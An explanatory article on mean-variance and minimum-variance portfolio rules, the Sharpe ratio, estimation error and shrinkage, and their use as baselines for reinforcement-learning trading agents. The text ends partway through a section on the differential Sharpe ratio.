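# Mean-Variance and Minimum-Variance Portfolio Rules as Benchmarks for Trained Trading Agents

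## What are the two portfolio rules, and what does the Sharpe ratio measure?

Mean-variance and minimum-variance allocation are two classical rules for dividing money among risky assets such as shares and bonds. Both go back to Harry Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952), the article that founded modern portfolio theory, and both can be computed from past prices. Machine-learning researchers use the rules as benchmarks for agents, which are programs trained to manage a portfolio. They run the agent and the rules on the same assets over the same period and compare their Sharpe ratios. A portfolio's Sharpe ratio is its average return in excess of a riskless investment's return, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

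Profit would be a simpler score, but it is a poor measure of skill because most of an agent's profit or loss comes from the movement of the market and the amount of risk it takes. A useful comparison has to account for both. Suppose an agent turns $100 into $125 during a year in which the stock market rises by 22%. A fund that holds the whole market would have earned $22 of that $25. The other $3 could come from taking more risk. An investor who borrowed $17 at 4% interest and put all $117 into the same fund would also have finished the year with about $125, but would have lost about $26 if the market had fallen by 22%.

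### Return, variance and diversification

An asset's return over a period is its change in value plus any income it pays, divided by its value at the start. Excess return is that return minus the return on a riskless investment over the same period. Treasury bills, which are short-term US government debt, usually serve as the riskless investment. A share that returns 9% in a year when bills pay 4% has an excess return of 5%.

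Portfolio theory treats next year's return as a random quantity because nobody knows it in advance. Its expected value is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its variance is the expected squared distance from that average, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which has the same units as the return. The covariance of two assets' returns is the expected product of their deviations from their own averages, and it is positive when the two assets tend to do well and badly together. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The covariance matrix is a table with the assets' variances on the diagonal and their covariances everywhere else.

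The expected return of a portfolio is the weighted average of the expected returns of its assets. Risk combines differently. If a portfolio puts shares w_A and w_B of the money into assets A and B, its variance is

w_A² × var(A) + w_B² × var(B) + 2 × w_A × w_B × cov(A, B).

*Introduction to Portfolio Theory* (Zivot, 2021) proves that the standard deviation of a portfolio holding positive amounts of two assets is below the weighted average of their standard deviations, unless their correlation is 1. Investors call this reduction in risk "diversification", and it occurs even when the assets have a moderate positive correlation.

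Diversification has a limit, which is simplest to see with the equal-weight rule, or 1/N, which puts the same share of money into each of N assets and estimates nothing. Zivot (2021), in *Portfolio Theory with Matrix Algebra*, derives the portfolio's variance as the average variance of the assets divided by N, plus their average covariance times (1 − 1/N). As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the portfolio's variance approaches the average covariance. If each asset has a standard deviation of 20% and every pair has a correlation of 0.25, an equal-weight portfolio of ten assets has a standard deviation of 11.4%, and a portfolio of a hundred has 10.1%. Adding more assets never brings it below 10%. Markowitz similarly argued that sixty railway securities diversify a portfolio less well than the same number spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms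 in one industry tend to do badly at the same time.

### Markowitz's problem

Markowitz divided investing into two stages. The investor first forms beliefs about how securities will perform, then uses those beliefs to choose a portfolio. His 1952 article covers only the second stage. It opens by rejecting the obvious rule of maximising expected return. Under that rule, the investor puts all the money into the security with the highest expected return or, if several tie for highest, counts any mix of them as equal to holding just one. The rule therefore never ranks a diversified portfolio above every undiversified one. Since investors do diversify, and are sensible to do so, Markowitz rejected the rule both as a description of behaviour and as advice.

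He proposed instead that investors treat expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable. A portfolio is efficient if no other available portfolio has a lower variance with at least the same expected return, or a higher expected return with at most the same variance. To find the efficient portfolios, a computer sets a target for expected return, finds the weights that reach it with the lowest variance, then repeats this for higher targets. The results form a curve called the efficient frontier on a chart of risk against expected return. The curve begins at the portfolio with the lowest variance and, if the investor may not borrow or sell short, ends at the portfolio with the highest expected return.

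The frontier contains many portfolios, and in Markowitz's account the investor looks at the available combinations and picks one. A computer benchmark has no investor to make that choice, so whoever programs it must choose a point on the frontier beforehand. "Mean-variance" is therefore an incomplete description of a benchmark unless the researcher also states which point was chosen.

### The formulas

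Let Σ be the covariance matrix, μ the list of expected excess returns, **1** a list of ones and w the list of portfolio weights. If weights may be negative, two of the points have exact formulas.

The minimum-variance rule holds the portfolio with the lowest variance among all those that invest the whole sum:

w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**).

The numerator multiplies the inverse of the covariance matrix by the list of ones, and the denominator is a single number that makes the weights add up to 1. Zivot derives the formula with calculus, but it also follows from a simpler argument. In the lowest-variance portfolio, every asset must have the same covariance with the portfolio. If one asset had a lower covariance than another, the investor could reduce the variance by moving a little money from the second to the first. Setting all those covariances equal and solving for the weights gives the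 formula, which does not use expected returns.

The highest-Sharpe version of the mean-variance rule puts the expected excess returns where the ones were:

w = Σ⁻¹μ / (**1**′Σ⁻¹μ).

Here each asset's covariance with the portfolio is proportional to its expected excess return, so every asset earns the same reward for the risk it adds. After a long fall in prices, the estimated excess returns can be negative, and the formula's denominator may then be negative too. Dividing by it reverses every position and produces the fully invested portfolio with the worst Sharpe ratio instead of the best. A careful implementation checks the denominator's sign and, if it is not positive, moves into the riskless asset or switches to another rule.

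A third possibility is to state a risk aversion γ and maximise expected excess return minus γ/2 times the variance. If the investor can lend and borrow at the riskless rate, the solution is w = Σ⁻¹μ/γ, with the remaining money in bills. The risky assets have the same proportions as in the highest-Sharpe mix whatever the value of γ, so a cautious investor and a bold one would differ only in how much they keep in bills.

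The two rules agree when every asset has the same positive expected excess return. In that case μ is a multiple of **1**, so the minimum-variance portfolio also has the highest Sharpe ratio. If all assets also have the same variance and all pairs have the same correlation, both formulas give equal weights. Someone who uses minimum-variance or equal weights to seek a high Sharpe ratio therefore acts as if the corresponding conditions were roughly true, or as if the data were too poor to show otherwise.

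Neither formula specifies how to estimate μ and Σ. Markowitz suggested using averages and covariances from some past period as a tentative set, which people with practical judgment would then revise, and he expected researchers to find better methods. Benchmarks in agent studies usually omit the revision. A program computes the estimates over a lookback window, say the last 252 trading days, and puts them straight into the formula. Haugh (2016), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and the CAPM*, warns that the resulting weights are typically very sensitive to those estimates. The estimation error, which is the gap between estimated and true values, largely determines how well the rules perform in practice.

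### What a long-only limit changes

A negative weight means a short sale, in which the investor borrows an asset, sells it, and uses the proceeds to buy more of the others. Markowitz excluded short sales from the start, and many funds are not allowed to make them. Many trading agents also cannot make them, because their last step converts the outputs into positive weights that add up to 1.

With such a limit, the formulas above no longer apply in general. A numerical optimiser must search for the best weights, and it often sets several of them to exactly zero. Zivot's three-stock example, with monthly data for the five years to January 2000, shows that the limit can affect the two rules very differently. Microsoft had an average return of 4.27% a month, Starbucks 2.85% and the retailer Nordstrom 0.15%, while bills paid 0.5%. The minimum-variance portfolio holds 44% Microsoft, 37% Nordstrom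 and 19% Starbucks. These weights are all positive, so a long-only limit does not change them.

The highest-Sharpe formula gives a very different portfolio on the same inputs: about 103% Microsoft, 30% Starbucks and −33% Nordstrom. Nordstrom earned less than bills, so the portfolio includes a short position in it to fund more of the other two. Under a long-only limit, the best mix is about 79% Microsoft and 21% Starbucks, with no Nordstrom, and the monthly Sharpe ratio falls only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.40. The limit may even help in practice, since the short position depends entirely on the assumption that five unusual years for these companies were a fair guide to the future.

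An agent and its benchmark therefore need the same limits. If the benchmark can sell short and the agent cannot, or if only one of them may borrow, they are choosing from different sets of portfolios.

### The Sharpe ratio

The economist William Sharpe introduced the ratio in 1966, in an article on the performance of mutual funds, and called it the reward-to-variability ratio. In 1994 he revised the definition in an article titled *The Sharpe Ratio*, by which time the rest of the profession had named it after him. The revised version first subtracts a benchmark's return from the investment's return in each period, then divides the average of these differences by their standard deviation. When the benchmark is a riskless asset with a constant rate, the definitions of 1966 and 1994 give the same number. Agent studies nearly always use the riskless version:

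Sharpe ratio = average excess return / standard deviation of excess return.

The Sharpe ratio's most useful property is that it does not change with the size of the position. Sharpe's slides *Mutual Fund Performance Measures, Factor Models, and Fund Style and Selection* show that multiplying a position by k multiplies both the average and the standard deviation of its excess return by k, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The borrower in the opening example took more risk than the market fund and earned more, but his Sharpe ratio was the same. This assumes that he can borrow at the riskless rate, and Zivot points out that most investors pay far more.

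Zivot's two-stock example shows that a portfolio with a higher expected return can have a lower Sharpe ratio. One portfolio splits the money equally between the stocks and has an expected return of 11.5% with a standard deviation of 13.2%. Another sells the safer stock short to put 150% of the money into the riskier one, which raises the expected return to 23.5% and the standard deviation to 40%. With bills yielding 3%, the Sharpe ratio is 0.64 for the equal split and 0.51 for the second portfolio, which has about twice the expected return but three times the risk. An investor willing to take that much risk could expect a higher return by borrowing at the bill rate to buy more of the equal split.

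The term "Sharpe ratio" refers to two quantities. The forecast ratio uses the expected excess return and standard deviation of a future period, neither of which anyone can observe. The realised ratio uses the average and standard deviation of past returns. Sharpe's slides describe the usual practice as using the past, such as the last 36 months, to predict the future, such as the next month. An agent study reports the realised ratio, but the reader generally wants the forecast one, and the two can differ widely over a short test.

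According to Sharpe, the ratio suits an investor who will hold one fund and adjust the risk by lending or borrowing. For an investor choosing several funds to hold together, the slides conclude that no single measure is sufficient, because the value of each fund depends on what else the investor owns. The same caution applies to an agent that manages only part of a client's money.

Even for a single fund, the Sharpe ratio measures risk only by standard deviation, and a strategy with rare, very large losses can score well for years.

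### A worked example

Suppose asset A has an expected excess return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, the figures for asset B are 4% and 10% respectively, and their correlation is 0.25. The variances are 0.04 and 0.01, and the covariance is 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.005.

For two assets the minimum-variance formula reduces to a single fraction. The share of A is the variance of B minus the covariance, divided by the sum of both variances minus twice the covariance:

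(0.01 − 0.005) / (0.04 + 0.01 − 0.01) = 0.125.

In the highest-Sharpe portfolio, A's share is proportional to 0.08 × 0.01 − 0.04 × 0.005 = 0.0006, and B's share is proportional to 0.04 × 0.04 − 0.08 × 0.005 = 0.0012. So one third of the money goes into A and two thirds into B.

| Portfolio | Share in A | Expected excess return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 100% | 8.0% | 20.0% | 0.40 |
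| Only B | 0% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 0.40 |
| Minimum variance | 12.5% | 4.5% | 9.7% | 0.46 |
| Equal weight | 50% | 6.0% | 12.2% | 0.49 |
| Highest Sharpe | 33.3% | 5.3% | 10.5% | 0.51 |

"Only A" would rank first by profit, but it ties for last by Sharpe ratio. All three mixtures have higher Sharpe ratios than either asset alone, entirely because of diversification. The minimum-variance portfolio has a higher expected return and lower risk than B alone, even though it includes some of A, which is twice as volatile as B.

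In the bottom rows, the highest-Sharpe rule beats the equal-weight rule by only 0.02, even though it uses the true expected returns and covariances. The gap would be wider if the assets' Sharpe ratios were less similar, but modest errors in the inputs can eliminate a gap this small.

The investor's risk aversion, γ, determines how much money goes into the same mix of A and B. With γ = 5, the investor puts 32% of the money into A, 64% into B and 4% into bills. With γ = 10, the holdings of A and B halve and bills rise to 52%. The Sharpe ratio is 0.51 in both cases, but the expected profit is twice as high with γ = 5.

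### Quoting the ratio per year

The Sharpe ratio depends on the length of the return period, so daily and monthly ratios are not directly comparable. The convention is to annualize the ratio by multiplying it by the square root of the number of periods in a year, which is √12 (about 3.5) for monthly returns and √252 (about 15.9) for daily stock returns. A daily ratio of 0.05, for example, is about 0.79 when annualized.

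The square root arises because average returns and risk grow at different rates over time. Ignoring compounding, the average excess return over twelve months is twelve times the monthly one. If monthly returns are independent and equally variable, the variance is also twelve times as large, so the standard deviation is only √12 times as large. The Sharpe ratio divides the average excess return by the standard deviation, so it grows by a factor of 12/√12, or √12.

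Real returns are not always independent. When good months tend to follow good months, risk over a year is larger than the shortcut implies. Lin and Chou note that assuming independence overstates long-horizon Sharpe ratios when returns are positively dependent and understates them when the dependence is negative. Suppose a strategy has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.20, and the correlation between one month's return and the next is 0.2, fading geometrically over longer gaps. The shortcut gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.69, while the correct figure is about 0.58. This overstatement of a fifth is several times larger than the difference between equal weight and the best possible portfolio in the example above. The error matters most when one side of a comparison holds assets that trade rarely, because stale prices make returns look smooth and dependent.

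### Agents and backtests

Many of the agents compared with these rules are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as recent prices and its current holdings. It then takes an action by choosing the portfolio weights for the next period, and receives a numerical reward, such as the portfolio's return over that period. The agent's policy, usually a neural network with many adjustable settings, maps observations to actions. Training adjusts these settings over thousands of rounds to increase the total reward.

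The agent's settings start at random values, and chance also decides which actions it tries during training. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two training runs that differ only in their seeds produce agents that may trade quite differently and earn different Sharpe ratios. The portfolio rules don't vary in this way, because the same prices always give the same weights.

To score the agent and the rules, researchers run a backtest, which replays recorded prices one period at a time. On each date, the program gives the agent only the information an investor could have had by then, and the agent returns its portfolio weights. The program applies the market's actual returns for the next period, subtracts trading costs if the researcher has included them, and moves on to the next date. Each portfolio rule goes through the same loop, with new averages and covariances computed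 from its lookback window whenever it is due to trade. At the end, the program computes a Sharpe ratio from each series of period returns. Researchers train the agent on an earlier stretch of history and test it on a later one, because an agent tested on its training data could score well by having memorised it.

Recorded prices do not react to the agent's trades. In a real market, a large purchase pushes the price up, but in a simple replay the agent can buy any amount at the recorded price. The replay also contains only one version of history. A test on 2019 to 2021 includes one pandemic crash and one rapid recovery, so every strategy's score depends heavily on what it happened to hold during them.

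### Opponents and score

The two portfolio rules are the benchmarks for the trading agent, and the Sharpe ratio is the measure used to compare the agent with them. The ratio adjusts for the amount of risk taken, so borrowing to double every position leaves it unchanged. It does not adjust for how well the market did. If the market's excess return is 18% in a good year and its standard deviation is 12%, a fund that simply holds the whole market has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5. Readers therefore can't judge an agent's ratio of 1.5 for that year without knowing the two rules' ratios on the same assets and dates.

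Figures for mutual funds in the mid-1990s, from Sharpe's slides, show how much the market can blur the ranking. Sharpe ranked funds within their categories by the ordinary Sharpe ratio, then by a version that subtracts the return of a benchmark portfolio matched to each fund's style instead of the return on bills. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.74, so the ordinary ratio partly reflected the kind of shares a fund held rather than the manager's choices among them. Studies of trading agents rarely adjust the score this way, and instead rely on the strategies they compare the agent with to show what the market offered without any training.

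The two rules also have different objectives. The highest-Sharpe rule maximises the measure the study reports, based on the rule's own estimates. The minimum-variance rule minimises only risk, so it can achieve the lowest possible risk and still have a lower Sharpe ratio than the other rule, as in the two-asset example. An agent that takes twice the risk of the minimum-variance rule can therefore score better in the study, but a client who asked for the lowest-risk portfolio would still prefer the rule.

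## How good are the two rules on data they have not seen?

The worked example gave the highest-Sharpe rule the true expected returns and covariances, so no other portfolio of A and B could have a higher Sharpe ratio than the one it chose. In a backtest, the rule has only estimates from its lookback window, and its score comes from the months that follow, which researchers call "out of sample". A rule that looks excellent on the data used to set its weights often does worse out of sample than an equal split of the money.

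### How estimation error reaches the weights

Asset A's true expected excess return is 8% a year, and the highest-Sharpe formula puts a third of the money into it. A's share falls to 12.5% if the investor estimates the return at 4%, and rises to 50% if the estimate is 12%.

Errors of this size are common. The standard error of an average return, which is its typical distance from the true mean, equals the standard deviation of one year's return divided by the square root of the number of years. With five years of data, the standard error of A's mean is 20%/√5, or about 9 percentage points. Using daily instead of monthly prices does not help, because an asset's average return over five years depends essentially on its first and last prices. To reduce the standard error to 2 points, the investor would need a hundred years of data, and the asset would have to stay the same throughout.

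If the estimate of A's mean is one standard error too low, at −0.9%, the formula sells A short, with a weight of −22%. The portfolio's true Sharpe ratio is then 0.26, compared with 0.49 for an equal split.

The weights swing further when assets resemble each other. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give the example of two assets that both have a mean of 8%, a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The correct weights are 50% each, but an investor who estimates the first mean at 9% gets 635% and −535%. That portfolio's expected return is still 8%, but its standard deviation rises to about 26%. The formula assigns the largest positions where the estimates differ most, and with assets this similar the difference is mostly noise. The economist Richard Michaud called mean-variance optimisation an "error-maximiser" for this reason.

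The minimum-variance rule avoids the worst of this because it needs no means, and standard deviations are much easier to estimate. With 60 monthly returns, the standard error of a standard deviation is about 9% of its value, so A's 20% might come out as 18% or 22%. Daily data over the same five years would cut the error to about 2%, if returns were independent and normally distributed. An estimate of 18% or 22% moves A's minimum-variance weight from 12.5% to 16% or 9%, but the portfolio's true standard deviation stays at 9.7% either way. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) reviews earlier research and likewise concludes that errors in expected returns do far more damage than errors in covariances. The rule's drawback is that it ignores any useful information in the means. In the two-asset example, this lowers the Sharpe ratio by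 about 0.04, much less than one bad estimate of A's mean would.

### Fourteen models against an equal split

The best-known test of these rules is DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, the published version of the 2006 draft. It compares 14 portfolio models with the equal-weight rule, 1/N, on seven datasets of monthly returns. The models include plain mean-variance, minimum variance, versions of both without short sales, holding the whole market, mixtures of rules, and several Bayesian methods, which combine past averages with a prior belief about returns. The datasets cover US sectors and industries, national stock indexes, and US shares grouped by company size and book-to-market ratio (a firm's accounting value relative to its market value).

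In the main test, each model had a lookback window of 120 months and set new weights every month. DeMiguel and colleagues scored the results on three measures:

- the Sharpe ratio;
- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the riskless return an investor would accept in place of the strategy (in practice the average excess return minus γ/2 times the variance, with γ = 1);
- turnover, the share of the portfolio traded each month.

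No model was consistently better than 1/N on any of them. The plain mean-variance rule had a lower Sharpe ratio than 1/N on every dataset in the draft's results. The table shows three of these datasets, with the monthly ratios annualized. "In sample" means that the rule used the whole history to set its weights.

| Dataset | Equal weight | Mean-variance, in sample | Mean-variance, out of sample |
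|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.28 |
| International indexes | 0.44 | 0.72 | −0.25 |
| US size and book-to-market groups, with four factors | 0.61 | 1.86 | −0.01 |

The in-sample column shows the gain that would have come from knowing the average returns perfectly, and the loss from estimation error was larger than that gain.

Some of the collapse happens because the sum in the formula's denominator can be close to zero, which makes the weights enormous. On the industry data, one short position reached about 38,000 times the investor's wealth. No real fund would hold such a portfolio, and a rule that prevented it would have done better. But the version without short sales, which cannot produce such weights, also had a lower Sharpe ratio than 1/N on four of the six datasets in the draft's table.

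The minimum-variance rule did better than the mean-variance rule. Without short sales, it beat 1/N on four of the six datasets, but the advantage was statistically significant (unlikely to be due to luck) on at most one. DeMiguel and colleagues proposed 1/N as the first benchmark that any more elaborate strategy should beat, and many later studies have used it that way. They did not recommend equal weights as an investment.

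### What the 3,000 months assume

The same study estimates that, for the US stock market, the mean-variance rule would need a lookback window of about 3,000 months (250 years) to beat 1/N on average with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months.

A simplified case shows where these numbers come from. Suppose the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the means. Let S be the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio, S_EW that of the equal-weight portfolio, N the number of assets and M the number of months in the window. The gain from optimising is proportional to S² − S_EW², and the cost of estimation error is proportional to N/M. The mean-variance rule comes out ahead when

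M > N / (S² − S_EW²).

The paper's values for US shares are 0.15 for S and 0.12 for S_EW. With 25 assets, the threshold is 25 / (0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,090 months, and with 50 assets it doubles. Estimating the covariances as well lengthens the window.

The number of months needed depends heavily on the gap between the two ratios. If S_EW is 0.08 instead of 0.12, 25 assets need about 1,600 months. If the ratios are 0.40 and 0.20, closer to the in-sample US sector data, a little over 200 months are enough. In a simulated market where equal weights were almost ideal, with ratios of 0.1477 and 0.1447, the figure rose to 29,227 months, mostly because there was little to gain over equal weights.

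The calculation also assumes normally distributed returns whose means and covariances never change, and a mean-variance rule with no limits and no correction for estimation error. It judges portfolios by expected return minus a penalty for variance, so an estimated portfolio scores lower if it is too large, which would not affect its Sharpe ratio. *Sample selection bias, return moments, and the performance of optimal versus naive diversification* (Li, 2016) shows through a derivation that the calculation also gives the equal-weight investor the ideal split between shares and bills, which real investors would have to estimate. The 3,000-month figure therefore applies to one rule in one kind of market, and a benchmark with sensible limits may need far less data.

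### Replications and disputes

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023 and trading costs of 0.5% of the amount traded. Again no rule beat 1/N on every dataset. But a rule had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in 19 cases, compared with five in the original study. Their threshold for significance was lenient, but 19 is still well above the about seven wins that luck alone would produce in 72 comparisons if all the rules were equally good.

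Gelmini and Uberti attribute the increase to the higher volatility of recent decades, but that explanation is plausible only for some kinds of volatility, and they did not separate the kinds. In simulations by DeMiguel and colleagues, optimisation did better when the risk specific to each asset was higher. Such risk lowers the Sharpe ratio of an equal split but leaves the best possible ratio unchanged, so there is more to gain from optimising. Li's derivation shows the opposite effect when all volatilities rise in proportion, as they may in a crisis that hits every share at once.

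Another explanation is the choice of datasets. Twelve of the 19 wins came from two datasets, both built from US shares sorted by size and book-to-market ratio. Sorting shares this way creates groups whose average returns have differed for long periods, which is when estimated means are most useful. Li tested how much the choice of dataset matters, using 13 rules that earlier papers had presented as better than 1/N. All 13 beat 1/N on a standard set of 25 such groups. Li then built 6,000 datasets from randomly chosen US shares, and none of the 13 rules beat 1/N significantly in more than 10% of them. Most did significantly worse than 1/N overall.

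Li finds that optimisation helps most when expected returns are high and differ widely between assets, and when volatilities are low. For each rule, a strategy that used such features of past returns to switch between the rule and 1/N beat 1/N significantly across the 6,000 datasets.

Optimisation does seem to help in some markets. *Optimal and naive diversification in an emerging market* tested 13 rules on mainland Chinese shares from 1996 to 2016. Two mean-variance rules without short sales beat 1/N, even after trading costs, and did especially well with many assets. Trading costs almost eliminated the gains of the versions that allowed short sales. The study attributes the gains to Chinese shares being mispriced more often, which made past average returns more informative. Minimum variance, which does not use average returns, did not beat 1/N.

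Minimum variance also did poorly in *Portfolio Optimization under Heavy Tails and Asymmetric Volatility* (2026), which tested exchange-traded funds with exposure to Taiwan. The rule's median Sharpe ratio without short sales was slightly negative, while equal weight had the highest median of the strategies compared. An agent study that includes only one of these benchmarks may therefore be using the weaker one for its market.

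### Shrinkage

Better estimates of the covariance matrix are the most common remedy for estimation error. With N assets, the matrix contains N(N + 1)/2 different numbers, which is 55 for ten assets and 1,275 for fifty. When there are about as many assets as observations, there is too little past data to estimate all of these accurately. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) treat this case as typical of many real problems. If the assets outnumber the observations, the matrix computed from past returns has no inverse, so the formulas for both rules fail.

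Ledoit and Wolf (2003), in *Improved estimation of the covariance matrix of stock returns*, proposed a weighted average of two matrices. The first is the sample covariance matrix, computed directly from past returns. The second, called the target, has a much simpler structure. In the 2003 article it is a single-index matrix, in which shares move together only because each of them follows the market. Other targets give every pair of assets the same correlation, or assume equal variances and no correlation. The estimate is

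shrunk matrix = δ × target + (1 − δ) × sample matrix,

where δ, the shrinkage intensity, lies between 0 and 1. The sample matrix is noisy but has no systematic slant, and the target is stable but somewhat wrong. As *Shrinkage Estimators for Mean and Covariance* (2026) explains, the best δ minimises the expected squared distance between the estimate and the true matrix. The program estimates it from the data: δ is larger when the sample entries are noisy and smaller when the target fits badly.

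Shrinkage can make the weights of the two nearly identical assets much less extreme. Suppose the assets belong to a larger group with an average correlation of 0.5, and the program shrinks their correlation of 0.99 towards that average with δ = 0.3, giving 0.843. With the same mistaken means of 9% and 8%, the formula applied to this pair now gives weights of 85% and 15% instead of 635% and −535%. The new correlation is further from the truth, but the portfolio's true Sharpe ratio rises from 0.31 back to about 0.40.

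Ledoit and Wolf state in *Honey, I Shrunk the Sample Covariance Matrix* that "nobody should be using the sample covariance matrix" to optimise portfolios. Shrinking the covariances does not correct the estimated mean returns, but an investor can shrink these too by moving each one towards a common value. The Bayes-Stein rule does this, but in the tests by DeMiguel and colleagues its Sharpe ratios were only slightly higher than those of the plain mean-variance rule, because its weights still followed the noisy average returns too closely.

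### Why a ban on short sales can help

A ban on short sales can act as another form of shrinkage. In the two-asset example, suppose the investor estimates the correlation at 0.6 instead of the true 0.25. The estimated covariance is then 0.012, which is more than B's own variance of 0.010, so the minimum-variance formula gives A a short position, with a weight of −7.7%.

If short selling is banned, the weight of A is zero. The unrestricted formula would have given the same answer if the estimated covariance had been 0.010 instead of 0.012, so the ban in effect moves the estimate closer to the true value of 0.005. Ravi Jagannathan and Tongshu Ma proved in 2003 that the ban is equivalent to lowering covariance estimates for any number of assets, a result that Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang restate in *A Note on "Risk reduction in large portfolios"*. The ban in effect lowers the estimates for the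 assets that the formula would otherwise sell short. These assets tend to have unusually high estimated covariances, which are more often too high than too low. If the high covariance is real, the ban makes the portfolio riskier than it needs to be.

With the mean-variance rule, banning short sales has the same effect as changing the estimated expected returns. When A's mean was estimated at −0.9%, the formula sold A short and the true Sharpe ratio fell to 0.26. With the ban, all the money goes into B and the ratio is 0.40. The unrestricted formula would have given the same portfolio if the estimate had been 2%, which is still too low but closer to the true 8%.

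Shrinking the covariance matrix helps less once short selling is banned. Jagannathan and Ma found that the sample covariance matrix then performed almost as well as more refined estimates. But the portfolios can become concentrated. *Understanding the Long-Only Minimum Variance Portfolio* (2026) reports that the rule chose only 65 of 1,000 stocks, mostly ones that moved little with the market. An agent that spreads its money across all 1,000 may beat such a portfolio in a strong market simply because it holds more of the stocks that rose.

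### Ten US industries from 1990 to 2025

*Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning* (Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a method for checking whether a trained agent follows its mandate, but it also compares the classical rules on ten US industry portfolios over the 432 months from January 1990 to December 2025. Each rule used a 120-month window, with no short selling and a trading cost of 0.1% of the amount traded. The mean-variance rules maximised expected excess return minus costs and five times the variance, which corresponds to γ = 10.

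| Rule | Sharpe ratio | Average excess return minus five times variance (hundredths of a percent per month) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum variance | 0.645 | 5.3 |
| Equal weight | 0.622 | −11.9 |
| Mean-variance, market-factor covariances | 0.585 | −4.7 |
| Mean-variance, fitted reference | 0.570 | −8.5 |
| Mean-variance, sample covariances | 0.555 | −10.1 |

The fitted reference shrinks the covariance matrix by a fixed 10%. Mean-variance versions with three kinds of Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage had Sharpe ratios between 0.547 and 0.572, so the choice among the three hardly mattered. All of these rules used the same unadjusted average returns, and earlier evidence suggests those averages were the bigger problem.

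The gap between minimum variance and equal weight is too small to rank them. The last column also shows that the order depends on the measure. Equal weight is second by Sharpe ratio but last by the criterion the mean-variance rules are designed to maximise, because it took more risk than an investor with the risk aversion assumed in that criterion would want.

These results are much less extreme than those of 2009. With ten assets, ten years of data and no short sales, the mean-variance rule trailed 1/N by only about 0.05. With these limits, the rule is a fair benchmark, and beating it is a harder test for an agent than beating the unrestricted formula. The industry portfolios are research data that their compiler revises over time, so an investor could not have earned exactly these returns.

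### What makes a baseline strong or weak

A baseline is a strategy that the agent has to beat. No single rule performs best in every case, so a strong set of baselines contains at least four: equal weight, minimum variance with a shrunk covariance matrix, a mean-variance rule with shrunk means and covariances, and a fund that holds the whole market. The baselines need the same limits, trading costs, and option to move into cash as the agent.

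A poorly chosen lookback window is the easiest way to weaken a baseline, often by accident. In a study of reinforcement-learning agents, Sood and colleagues gave their mean-variance baseline a 60-day window. With that window, the estimate of asset A's annual mean would have a standard error of 41 percentage points, but the estimate of its standard deviation would be accurate to within about 9%. A short window of daily data can therefore suit minimum variance and still be far too short for mean-variance.

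Results do not improve steadily as the estimation window gets longer. On Gelmini and Uberti's industry data, the unrestricted mean-variance rule had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 0.67 with 60 months, 0.22 with 120 months and 1.37 with a window that kept all past data, while equal weight had a ratio of about 0.75. An agent with a ratio of 1 would therefore easily beat the rule with the 120-month window but fall well short of the rule that used all past data. Banning short sales removes most of this instability. The restricted rule had ratios of 0.60, 0.48 and 0.64 on the same data and windows.

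Trading costs and rebalancing dates matter because the rules trade very different amounts. In the 120-month test on those industries, equal weight traded 2.3% of the portfolio each month, minimum variance without short sales 5.8%, and mean-variance without short sales 19%. If trading costs 0.5% of the amount traded, the annual costs are about 0.14%, 0.35% and 1.1% of the portfolio. Charging these costs while making the rules trade back to their exact targets every day puts them at a disadvantage against an agent that has learned to skip small trades. Rebalancing monthly or yearly, or including a cost term in the optimiser, would similarly reduce the rules' trading costs.

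Researchers usually try several settings for the agent and keep the one that does best on data from before the test period. They can choose the rules' windows, shrinkage and rebalancing dates using the same data. If they tune only the agent, part of its lead over the rules may come from the tuning.

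## How is an agent trained for risk-adjusted return, and does it learn the mandate?

Reinforcement learning suits goals that can be written as a sum of rewards, because training raises the expected total of the agent's rewards. Later rewards are usually discounted by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. The value of the agent's situation today is this expected discounted total, which equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of its situation tomorrow. Many training algorithms use this relation, called the Bellman equation, to work out how much an action contributed to results that came much later.

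Unlike total return, variance and the Sharpe ratio are not sums of separate contributions from each period. Suppose one strategy earns excess returns of 2%, 0%, 2% and 0%, and another earns 5%, −3%, 5% and −3%. Both total 4%, so an agent rewarded with its returns gets the same total reward from either, but their per-period Sharpe ratios are 1 and 0.25. The effect of any single return on the ratio depends on all the other returns, including those still to come.

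Some researchers accept the mismatch. *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading* (2020) states that its ultimate objective is the highest Sharpe ratio, but its algorithm maximises the discounted sum of daily returns. Others have built rewards that reflect risk. These rewards bring the agent closer to a typical mandate, meaning the client's stated preferences and limits on return, risk, cost and permitted trades. However, each reward can still differ from the mandate in ways that a backtest does not reveal.

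### The differential Sharpe ratio

The best-known solution dates from 1998, when John Moody and his co-authors worked out how much each new return changes a running Sharpe ratio. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, Moody and Saffell used this result to train a system that switched between US shares and Treasury bills.

The program keeps two running averages, A for excess returns and B for their squares. After each period it moves both a small fraction η of the way towards the newest value R:

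A_t = A_{t−1} + η(R_t − A_{t−1})

B_t = B_{t−1} + η(R_t² − B_{t−1}).

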